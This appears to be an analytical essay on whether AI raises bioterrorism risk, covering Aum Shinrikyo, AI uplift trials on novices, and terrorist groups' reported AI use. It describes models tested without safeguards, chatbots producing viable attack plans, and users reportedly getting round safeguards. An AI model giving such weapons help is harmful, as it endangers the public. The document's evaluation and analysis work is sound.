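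Education is also a poor warning sign in the general population. The United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Almost no one with the training wants to misuse it. An analyst who flagged educated people would flag a vast number of harmless ones and still not distinguish someone who has read about a technique from someone who has used it for years.

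If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, Bruce Ivins killed more people with a biological weapon than Aum apparently did, and he had no sect, donations or territory. His case fits Ouagrham-Gormley's account well, because he learned his skills among experienced colleagues in a proper laboratory. However, explanations based on terrorist organisations are limited, because one trained insider can avoid the rivalries and internal secrecy of such groups.

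### What does Aum prove?

Marshall and Juelich say they have often heard police officers and security specialists cite Aum as proof that people exaggerate the risk of bioterrorism. The argument is that Aum had money, buildings, scientifically educated members and a leader who wanted mass deaths, so if any terrorist group could have built a large-scale biological weapon, it was Aum. It failed, so groups with less should fail too.

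Bergen makes a version of this argument about the years after 2001, when he thinks knowing more about Aum would have made American officials more sceptical about al-Qaeda. Other sceptics criticise how people talk about the danger. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, call current discussion of unconventional weapons fantastical and oppose policies built on nightmare scenarios. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, object to a habit of assuming that extremists of every kind adopt new technology quickly and well.

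The inference that other groups would fail because Aum Shinrikyo did holds only if groups can be ranked on a single scale, with Aum at the top. Aum may well have been one of the wealthiest groups, but it was probably also one of the worst managed, so its failure does not show that a poorer group with better judgement would fail too.

Marshall and Juelich challenge this part of the argument. They accept that Aum faced real scientific obstacles, but they deny that it had the expertise people credit it with, and they think its structure stopped it from using much of the expertise it did have. They argue that AI could help with both problems. They conclude that nobody should treat the past failures of well-resourced groups as evidence that such groups will fail again. Harmouch takes a similar view of al-Qaeda and argues that the technical barriers that once kept these weapons in the hands of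 states are eroding.

Their reply makes two arguments, and evidence for either tends to weaken the other. The first is that Aum was unusual, so its failure is a poor guide to other groups, whether or not they use AI. The second is that Aum's problems were common ones, which AI may now reduce. Marshall and Juelich point out that Aum was not the only group short of expertise, and al-Qaeda's bad experience with Rauf Ahmad supports this. But if other groups had the same trouble, Aum was a fairly good guide to what groups could do before AI, as the sceptics say.

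Some of Aum's faults look common. Every illegal project needs secrecy, and a group that wants to kill millions seems more likely than most to have a leader who tolerates no contradiction, since colleagues who were free to object would probably have objected to the plan. If so, the groups that most want such a weapon also tend to be poorly managed, which leaves them among the least able to make it. This is plausible but unproven, and there are too few groups to measure how strong the connection is.

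So the reply depends mainly on how much AI changes. It could plausibly make up for some missing expertise, since a group does not have to recruit a chatbot or trust it with the names of other members. Its effect on bad management is much less certain. Aum's leaders often made poor use of the knowledgeable people within reach, and leaders like that could also overrule a chatbot. Marshall and Juelich have some evidence that a violent organisation can adopt AI. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) recounts Juelich's interviews with former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, some of whom described units set up to use AI. None of the work they described involved unconventional weapons.

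Aum's own record also makes it difficult to blame everything on the organisation. Under the same leader, with the same secrecy and money, its chemical programme killed people and its biological programme apparently did not. If the organisation were the only cause, both programmes should have failed. Different people worked on each, which may explain part of the difference, but the nature of the tasks must have mattered as well.

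One case is also very little evidence in a statistical sense. Suppose that every group as rich and determined as Aum has the same chance p of succeeding, and that the groups succeed or fail independently. The chance that n such groups all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A cautious analyst might keep any value of p that gives the observed run of failures at least a 5% chance. The highest such value is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

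| Groups that tried and failed | Highest chance of success still compatible with the record |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |

Aum's failure alone is compatible with almost any chance of success. Adding the failures of al-Qaeda and the Islamic State lowers the upper limit on that chance to 63%, and even this favours the sceptics, because it assumes that all three groups made a comparable effort. Almost everyone believes the true chance was far lower, but they base this on knowledge of the science and on the trouble governments had with their own programmes. Aum's failure adds only a little to that evidence.

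A single failure is also compatible with a chance of success close to zero, and an account of Aum's mismanagement does not show that the group would have succeeded under better managers. Bad decisions are easy to find in any failed project. Successful organisations also make plenty of them, though fewer people look for them there.

NTI fairly points out that Aum is important because there are so few cases, but Aum's outsized influence doesn't show that it is typical. Ian Reader, a scholar of Japanese religion, writes that Aum became the "public face" of chemical and biological terrorism for officials around the world, and that specialists still debate whether it led the United States to underestimate more conventional threats.

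The testimony has its own problems. Danzig's team interviewed people about events some fifteen years earlier. Prisoners on death row may have had reasons to present themselves as less competent, less willing or less responsible than they were, and members who had lost a power struggle may have blamed the winners. The interviews are still far better than press reports. Where several members independently described the same rivalry, there is good reason to believe them. But no one can now ask many of the obvious follow-up questions, because Japan executed Asahara and twelve of his followers in July 2018.

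Bleek concludes that repeated failure did not dissuade Aum. Police ended its work with raids that began two days after the subway attack, so we know only how far the sect got in roughly five years. How far it would have got in ten depends on whether its members were learning from their failures, and the secrecy and rivalry that Marshall and Juelich describe suggest that they were learning slowly.

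## How much does AI help people who lack expertise?

Aum's members could not safely ask outsiders for help, but a beginner can ask a chatbot as many questions as he likes. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments called uplift studies to test whether the answers would enable him to do the work.

### How an uplift study works

The basic design is the same as in a medical trial. Researchers recruit volunteers, randomly assign them to two groups and give both groups the same task. One group can use AI and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in talent and effort, so a large gap between their results probably comes from the AI. Ideally, the graders do not know which group produced each piece of work.

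Studies define "novice" differently. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon study by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), generally sought volunteers who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. Most of its volunteers were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Neither study's sample looks much like the general public or the membership of a typical terrorist group.

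Researchers also have to decide what to score. Some give volunteers test questions, and others ask them for a written plan, which experts grade. A few put volunteers in a laboratory and check what they produce. Laboratory studies are slower and harder to organise, but they are closest to the real problem.

A study can find no difference even when AI helps, because it has too few participants to detect the effect. Suppose that AI triples beginners' success rate at a task, from one in ten to three in ten. With ten people in each group, a standard one-sided statistical test would detect this difference only about one time in seven. With 100 people in each group, it would do so more than nine times in ten. This probability is called the study's power. A null result from a study with low power can rule out only very large effects.

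How researchers express a result can also affect how alarming it sounds. If AI raises a success rate from 1% to 3%, the rate has tripled, but 97 people in 100 still fail.

### Written plans, 2024 and 2025

In early 2024, RAND published one of the first controlled exercises, in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. It assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot from the summer of 2023. According to Gupta and colleagues, RAND found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64), meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large 64% of the time. With only 15 teams, the exercise could have missed a real difference. Some teams also lost time because the chatbots refused to answer, so the exercise tested the products' safeguards as well as their knowledge.

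OpenAI avoided that problem in a trial it published in January 2024, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, by giving participants a research version of GPT-4 that refused less often. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and fifty were students with some training. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, AI raised the experts' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was a statistically significant sign of greater risk. Still, the people who knew more seemed to gain more, perhaps because beginners don't know what to ask or fail to notice wrong answers.

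The results looked different by May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's trial gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Each group had eight to ten people. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those using the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

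A plan that scores 2.53 times as high is not necessarily 2.53 times as likely to work, because it can improve in most respects and still contain a mistake that would ruin it. Anthropic had said of an earlier round, in March 2025, that even the best plan had such mistakes. But according to a summary of Opus 4's *System card*, or published test report, the company could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help to people with basic training, so it released the model with stronger safeguards.

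That decision put the burden of proof on the claim that the model was safe. A trial with eight or ten people in each group can easily fail to prove either that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. The RAND exercise, which some cite as reassurance, and Anthropic's, which others cite as a warning, both relied on small samples of written plans.

### Government tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, had examined more than 30 systems by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report's main result on novices again concerned written work. With AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write feasible instructions for a difficult virology procedure as they were with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI checked feasibility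 in a real laboratory, which is better evidence than a grader's opinion.

AISI also reported that novices with access to AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This result alone doesn't show how much AI helped, because some novices succeed without AI, and only a control group can show how many.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos, a US government laboratory, that compared beginners with and without AI on hands-on laboratory work. The pilot had only ten participants, too few for a statistically significant result.

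### The Active Site trial

The largest hands-on test comes from Active Site, a non-profit research organisation. From late June to late August 2025, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The volunteers worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no technical instruction. The study mainly measured how many people completed all three of the core tasks.

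The 77 people in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The 76 in the control group used the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of AI training before the researchers assigned the groups.

Hardly any participants finished. The table compares the results with what the researchers assumed when they planned the trial, and with predictions from experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of forecasting). The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes those predictions.

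| Share completing all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Experts' and superforecasters' prediction | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The AI group did slightly worse, but the gap is one person, too small to support a conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers designed the trial to detect roughly a doubling, and the results do not rule one out.

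A standard calculation from the same counts puts the upper limit on the absolute gain at about seven percentage points. The forecasters predicted fifteen, so they probably overestimated how many extra people AI would enable to do this work in eight weeks. They also overestimated how many people would succeed without AI.

Low success rates are what ruined the trial's power. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two true success rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs roughly

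n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. If the control group's true rate was 6.6% and AI doubled it, this gives about 320 people per group, four times as many as Active Site had.

The individual tasks had more successes to compare. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference was significant, but comparing several tasks and two sets of participants raises the odds of finding a significant difference by chance. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

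Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this sort by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the best single estimate of the effect, but the range includes 1, which would mean no effect.

AI seemed to help most with getting started. The researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the other participants reached the step. With more time, some of the AI group might have finished, or they might have got stuck slightly sooner at the same difficult steps as everyone else.

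Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any one AI model. As the weeks passed, those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it did.

More than half of the control group completed the cell culture task without a mentor or AI, although specialists had expected beginners to find it difficult because scientists normally learn it from a mentor. At least some of the knowledge that experts call tacit is therefore easier to pick up than they think.

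### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the Active Site participants' notebooks and AI conversations and found that the models had often given bad advice. They identified this as another cause of the Active Site result, which many people had taken as proof that information is not enough.

In one core task, participants had to choose materials and a method before doing any practical work. The original coding counted 56 people in the AI group who had requested the right materials, of whom 12 (21%) succeeded. But many of the 56 had asked for several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people used a combination that could have worked, which raises the success rate to 41%. The lower rate had made practical skill look like the main obstacle.

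The models' mistakes explain only part of the failure, since 17 of the 29 people who made a workable choice still failed. The 41% success rate may also overstate beginners' ability, because people careful enough to choose correctly were probably also better than average at the practical work. Mak had earlier co-written SecureBio's critique of the "myth" of tacit knowledge, so the reanalysis supports a position she already held, but the recount is based on what participants wrote in their notebooks at the time.

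The finding matters for forecasts because bad advice and lack of practical skill should change as obstacles at different speeds. A new model can correct bad advice for everyone at once, but each person has to learn practical skills separately. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. They tested this on the models and have not shown that beginners succeed more often with the newer ones.

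Beginners may also fail to use some of the help AI can give. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared people with and without AI on difficult biology questions and computer exercises. AI raised their accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 times refers to the odds of a correct answer. But models working alone often did better than the people using them, presumably because those people ignored good answers or asked poor questions. In the Active Site trial, people who used AI more did no better at cell culture than those who used it less.

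### The newest tests

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested an unreleased model by asking non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The instructions in some AI-assisted plans were rated as highly as an expert teacher's. But expert-quality explanations did not reliably lead to significantly better plans, and the study confirmed a material improvement over the control group only for radiological weapons.

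In one part of the study, a group of volunteers wrote a plan without AI and then revised it with AI in a second session. The researchers counted the improvement as uplift, but no group revised its plans without AI for comparison. People usually improve a draft when they come back to it, so some of the measured uplift may have come from the extra time.

Anthropic's latest judgements about its own models are more worrying. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 judged that the model "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" to make a known weapon. In 2025 the company had said only that it could not rule this out. Anthropic still thought Mythos 5.1 fell short of replacing the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon.

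Anthropic's recent human trials have mostly involved people who already have expertise. In April 2026, it ran two uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who held doctorates. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the results, participants using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors in a virology plan, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6. That is an improvement, but participants still made several critical errors on average, and a beginner would probably have caught fewer errors than a trained biologist.

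In the November trial of Mythos 5.2, expert teams worked on two research scenarios. In one, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have done the work in the 16 hours allowed without the model, and in the other, 14 of 16 said so. But graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). They estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without AI. The model apparently saved a lot of time, but the graders did not think the resulting plans would work.

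Such trials still depend on very few people. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, thought the human tests behind that decision may have involved fewer than ten experts, three of whom advised on chemical weapons.

Other recent tests leave out human participants. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one from OpenAI's latest system card that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own. The UK AI Security Institute's most recent work, *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), also tests AI agents. This may be the right priority if agents are going to do more of the work themselves, but it means the best hands-on evidence about novices is getting old.

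| Study | Participants | What they produced | Main result | Age of models in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Written plans | No significant difference | Over three years |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | Written answers | Small gains, not significant | Over three years |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Written plans | Scores 2.53 times as high with Opus 4 | About a year and a half |
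| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without | About a year and a half at the start of the trial |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | 16 in each of two scenarios, experts included | Written reports | None above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | About a month |

The Active Site volunteers began with models available in June 2025, more than sixteen months before the release described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Such delays are hard to avoid, according to a co-author of the trial writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial took four people more than a year to set up, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

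### What each measure leaves out

Test questions are the easiest measure to repeat with every new model, but they are becoming less useful. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the tasks in such tests no longer reveal much, and that recent gains are concentrated in the hardest ones. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how a beginner would perform in a laboratory. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of specialists on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, and Active Site's volunteers could use it throughout the trial.

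Asking people to write a plan tests more than their knowledge of isolated facts, because they have to connect the steps. But nobody carries out the plans, so graders have to guess whether they would work. A grader may reward a plan for being clear and complete, and chatbots are good at producing clear, complete text.

Laboratory trials show what people can do, but only in favourable conditions. Hong and colleagues supplied the building, equipment and materials, so they tested practical capability but mostly not access. They also separated the tasks, so nobody had to combine them into a complete project. The volunteers did not have to work in secret or under an impatient leader, as Aum's members did.

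The volunteers had some advantages over terrorists and some disadvantages. Most were university students, and they had regular hours and were paid to attend, which is true of few people planning an attack. But they could not study the subject at home, and they stopped after eight weeks, whereas a determined attacker could continue for years. He might also spend much longer learning to use AI well. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine. METR's author says that nobody yet knows whether trials like this one overestimate or underestimate the effect outside the laboratory.

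The control group is also becoming less realistic. Ordinary web searches now include AI summaries, which Hong and colleagues had to block. Their comparison still measures what AI adds in total, but a company deciding whether to release a new model needs to know how much that model adds to the ones people already have.

### Is practical skill still the limit?

The evidence that a lack of practical skill still holds novices back comes mainly from the Active Site trial. Ninety-five per cent of the people with AI failed to complete the core tasks, despite having a laboratory, supplies and models without the usual filters. The 17 people who made a workable choice and then failed are particularly good evidence, because bad advice about that choice cannot explain their failure. Most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed in early 2026 were more worried about sophisticated actors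 than about novices. One of their examples was a disgruntled virologist, who already has the practical skill.

The case that the limit is weakening rests on the trend in results. Anthropic's planning trial found larger gains than the RAND and OpenAI studies, although the designs differ too much for an exact comparison. AISI found a nearly fivefold effect on instructions that it checked in a laboratory. Beginners in the Active Site trial got further with AI even when they did not finish, and newer models have corrected some of the advice that held them back. Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggested to Transformer that people may call knowledge "tacit" because no person can connect so many scattered details without years of experience. An AI model may be able to connect them, in which case some of this knowledge can be written down.

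These two views conflict less than they seem to. The sceptics have the better evidence about what beginners could do in mid-2025, while most of the evidence that this has changed concerns written work or the models themselves. The Active Site result may no longer hold for the models of late 2026, but better advice does not necessarily mean that beginners have gained practical skill.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with current models. A repeat would not have to be much bigger than the original to be useful. METR's author gives a gain of fifteen percentage points as an example of a result that would change the risk assessment. If the control group again succeeded about 6.6% of the time, detecting such a gain would require about 80 people in each group, according to the formula above. The original trial had almost that many in each group and cost $1.9 million.

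## What have terrorists been seen doing with AI?

The people in uplift trials are volunteers, so to learn what terrorists themselves do with AI, researchers rely on former members of armed groups, criminal investigations, AI companies' records of their users, and public statements by security services.

News reports often mix evidence of what terrorists have done with tests of chatbots, which are a different kind of evidence. In November 2026, as Juelich notes, the US Government Accountability Office reported that four leading chatbots had produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked for them. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, mentions a similar test by Tech Against Terrorism, which helps technology companies keep terrorists off their services. Tech Against Terrorism put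 terrorism-related prompts to 27 AI models, and a third of them gave answers it judged helpful to terrorists. A terrorist could presumably have got the same answers, but neither test shows that any terrorist had asked for them.

### Boko Haram

The most detailed evidence comes from Antonia Juelich's study of Boko Haram. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published it on 10 July 2026, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The movement's two rival factions are the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), an Islamic State affiliate, and JAS, which most people still call Boko Haram.

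Juelich spoke to 27 former members from both factions in north-east Nigeria in summer 2025 and early 2026. She held 57 face-to-face interviews, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees had been mid-level commanders and technical specialists and were last involved in 2024. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, but she writes in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that the interviews still took a lot of trust-building.

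Fighters described AI as a general military adviser, which members consulted when planning missions, troubleshooting weapons or explosives, hiding their activities and reviewing missions afterwards. A former ISWAP commander said the group had used AI to learn how to jump trenches on motorcycles, and The Decoder reports that eight made the jump. Another fighter said, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy" (Washington Examiner, *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026). The danger of failed experiments is one reason terrorist groups stick to familiar weapons, so fighters who believe a chatbot removes that danger may become more willing to experiment, even if they are wrong.

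The factions' leaders organised the use of AI. Juelich told the news agency AFP that the factions had "dedicated units" for AI and ran training on it, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. One former ISWAP member recalled foreign trainers using a projector to demonstrate a chatbot to the group's top people. According to The Decoder, the reported training by Islamic State members began in 2023.

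None of this work involved unconventional weapons. Juelich writes that Boko Haram's use of AI "remains conventional", but adds as a warning that some former members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons. Their remark is hard to weigh because "considered" could mean a single conversation or a serious plan, and it does not link the idea to AI.

The study is strong evidence that Boko Haram adopted AI. The interviewees were there, Juelich met many of them more than once, and members of rival factions had little opportunity to agree on a story. The interviewees may still have exaggerated, because a man who has left a violent group might prefer to attribute what he did to a chatbot or a foreign trainer.

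The study is much weaker evidence of uplift. Nobody can compare the group's attacks with those it would have carried out without AI, and its fighters could also draw on the internet and the experience of foreign and Nigerian comrades, as eNCA notes. If the interviewees were last active in 2024, the chatbots they described were also from roughly the same generation as those RAND and OpenAI tested in their early trials. Newer models may be more useful to such a group, or may refuse its requests more often.

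ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as saying that users got round "some safeguards", but some accounts overstate the findings. ICCT, for example, says the study demonstrates how easily terrorist groups can get past all the chatbots' safeguards.

### Plots in Europe and North America

ICCT researchers Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova reviewed criminal cases and identified at least eleven terrorist or extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 in which someone used generative AI. They also analyse twelve violent plots in which chatbots played a part. They left out propaganda because they wanted to know whether AI helps people prepare attacks.

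The public may learn little at first about how a suspect used AI. In late August 2026, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that he used AI "in the potential planning of an attack". That wording does not show what he asked, what the chatbot answered, or whether the answer changed his plans.

Court records can eventually fill in such gaps. A conversation recovered from a suspect's phone is better evidence than an interview years later, because it dates from the time of the plot and so does not depend on anyone's memory, and because defence lawyers can challenge it. A charge sheet or police statement is weaker, because investigators choose which messages to include and present only their side.

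The review covers only two continents, so it leaves out attacks elsewhere, such as the Delhi car bombing of November 2025, whether or not they involved AI.

A count of AI-assisted plots is also hard to interpret without knowing the total number of plots. If half the young men in a country use chatbots for everyday planning, about half of the young men who plot attacks would probably use one too, even if it made no difference to the outcome. As chatbots become more common, the number of AI-assisted plots will rise even if the total number of plots does not. To show that AI matters, researchers would need evidence that a plotter got further than he otherwise would have, or that he would not have started without it.

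### Anthropic's September 2026 report

AI companies can see what people type before anyone suspects them of a crime, which police and researchers usually cannot. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from cyber-attacks and scams to weapons development. Anthropic chose them as the most notable and novel it had found, so they are not a representative sample.

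Five of the cases concern biology. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

| Subject of the research | What Claude did | Why Anthropic was concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Filters blocked the original request for help with a grant application; Claude later helped to edit research papers | The work could make the virus more harmful, and a military institute was due to carry it out |
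| Bird flu in mammals | Weaker models gave mostly clerical help with data and study design | The research could produce a virus with greater pandemic potential |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | A state-linked laboratory planned to work with live viruses |
| Animal venoms | Helped to build a catalogue of venom molecules and software for designing new ones | The project sought painkillers, but the same tools could produce incapacitating agents |
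| Toxins | Helped with computer design and with progress reports | The researcher, working for a national programme, asked for deliberately vague descriptions |

Anthropic calls the people involved working scientists and writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* was less careful and referred to "potential plots", although it also reported that Anthropic could not tell whether the purpose was legitimate. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the newspaper that nobody announces that they want to build a biological weapon and kill everybody.

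The strongest grounds for suspicion are that the users hid their locations and that one of them wanted the toxins described vaguely. But Anthropic does not offer its service in the regions where they worked, so an innocent scientist there would also have had to hide their location to use Claude. In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its rules on supported regions, and a ban on those grounds is not a finding about weapons.

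The report doesn't identify any of the five as a terrorist. Several had state funding or worked at state-linked institutions, and the bird flu researcher's group probably had the virus already. These scientists have the training, colleagues and facilities that al-Qaeda lacked. Anthropic concludes that the cases are evidence of dual-use research linked to "state actors of concern", not of an imminent biological threat that Claude has made worse. The company also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

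The report's section on conventional weapons describes a cell in northern Yemen, possibly part of a militant group, that Anthropic found using Claude in place of human software engineers on guided rockets and missiles. The cell test-fired a rocket, but the test seems to have failed, because within hours the users asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic does not name the organisation behind the cell. If it is the Houthi movement, which controls most of northern Yemen, it is closer to a government than to an ordinary terrorist group.

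The Yemeni cell had hidden the software's purpose, but Anthropic could still work it out because a guided missile has no civilian use. The cell was getting help with only one part of the job. Anthropic says the users in its weapons-building cases already had the hardware and knew how to use it. AI raised the capability of people who already had access by making up for a shortage of programmers.

### Reading intent from a log

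In biology, someone developing a vaccine and someone developing a weapon can ask the same question. Anthropic adds that a user may not know the purpose of the work. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A complete record of those researchers' questions would not have revealed an intention to build a weapon, because only their superiors had that intention.

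Anthropic also observes that openly malicious users are often not very sophisticated, since a capable person would hide their purpose. The most capable malicious users may look like ordinary scientists in the logs, so an analyst who saw only the obvious cases might wrongly conclude that people who want such weapons are always incompetent.

Even a very accurate filter would mostly flag harmless people, because so few users want to hurt anyone. Suppose that ten million people ask a chatbot about biology and ten of them mean harm. A filter flags 90% of the dangerous users and only one in 1,000 of the rest. It will flag 9 dangerous users and about 10,000 harmless ones, so the chance that a flagged user is dangerous is

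9 / (9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100.

These numbers are invented, but moderately different ones would lead to the same conclusion. Investigators can judge intent more reliably by looking at a whole account, as Anthropic did, and asking who the user is, what else he has asked and whether he has lied. The answers may justify closing the account, but they will seldom prove what he wanted.

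### The head of MI5

In his annual speech on 13 October 2026, Ken McCallum, the director general of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, warned of "terrorists seeking to exploit AI to improve reconnaissance and attack methodologies" and of drones that use AI (quoted in Adler, 2026, *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*). MI5 has caught potential attackers trying to use AI in this way, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), which covers the speech and McCallum's answers to journalists.

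The same summary says his greatest concern about the misuse of AI was terrorists developing biological weapons or even creating new pathogens. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI could "change the stakes" on such weapons.

The first warning describes people whom MI5 has caught, while the second describes something that might happen. None of these reports mentions a plot. A listener cannot tell whether MI5 knows of one that it cannot discuss, or has no case and is reasoning from what AI systems can do and how bad the result would be. The Joint Intelligence Committee's assessments of the 1990s at least separated signs of interest in such weapons from signs of possession.

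"Seeking to exploit" is also a cautious phrase, because it means that attackers tried to get something out of AI but leaves open whether they succeeded. Khanna (2026), in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, reported that terrorists were already exploiting AI for attack capabilities, which sounds more settled. Khanna also reports that McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which shows that the government takes the problem seriously but isn't evidence of what terrorists have done.

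### From propaganda to mass-casualty weapons

Most known uses of AI by terrorists serve purposes they had long before chatbots existed. Broekaert and Clarke mention propaganda, the radicalisation of lone attackers and operational planning. In June 2026 JCAT, a team of American counterterrorism agencies, issued *Terrorist Use of AI to Facilitate Fraud Requires Adaptability*, guidance for officials and companies that might come across AI-assisted fraud in support of terrorism.

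Some people treat such uses as the first step towards something much worse. Whether they are right depends on how much more common the uses are among groups that want mass-casualty weapons than among groups that don't. In symbols,

odds after = odds before × P(use | wants them) / P(use | does not want them)

where "use" means using AI for propaganda or conventional attacks. Suppose that one group in 50 wants such weapons, that 90% of those groups use AI in this way, and that 60% of the others do. The fraction is then 1.5. On learning that a group uses AI, an analyst should raise the probability that it wants mass-casualty weapons from 2% to about 3%. When nearly every group uses chatbots, the fraction will be close to 1 and the observation will be almost worthless as a sign of intent. Attempts to hire a specialist or obtain guarded materials would be much more informative.

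Terrorists' use of AI for conventional operations is better evidence about their capability. Boko Haram set up units, brought in trainers and taught its members to use AI. HSToday says this is sharply at odds with the prevailing view that jihadists are slow to use AI. It does weaken that view, but Boko Haram mainly used AI to get more out of its existing methods, which fits CSIS's argument that most groups innovate little because their existing methods work. Boko Haram already has members trained to use AI, but to build a mass-casualty weapon, its leaders would still have to decide to pursue one and find the scientists and materials.

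### No known case

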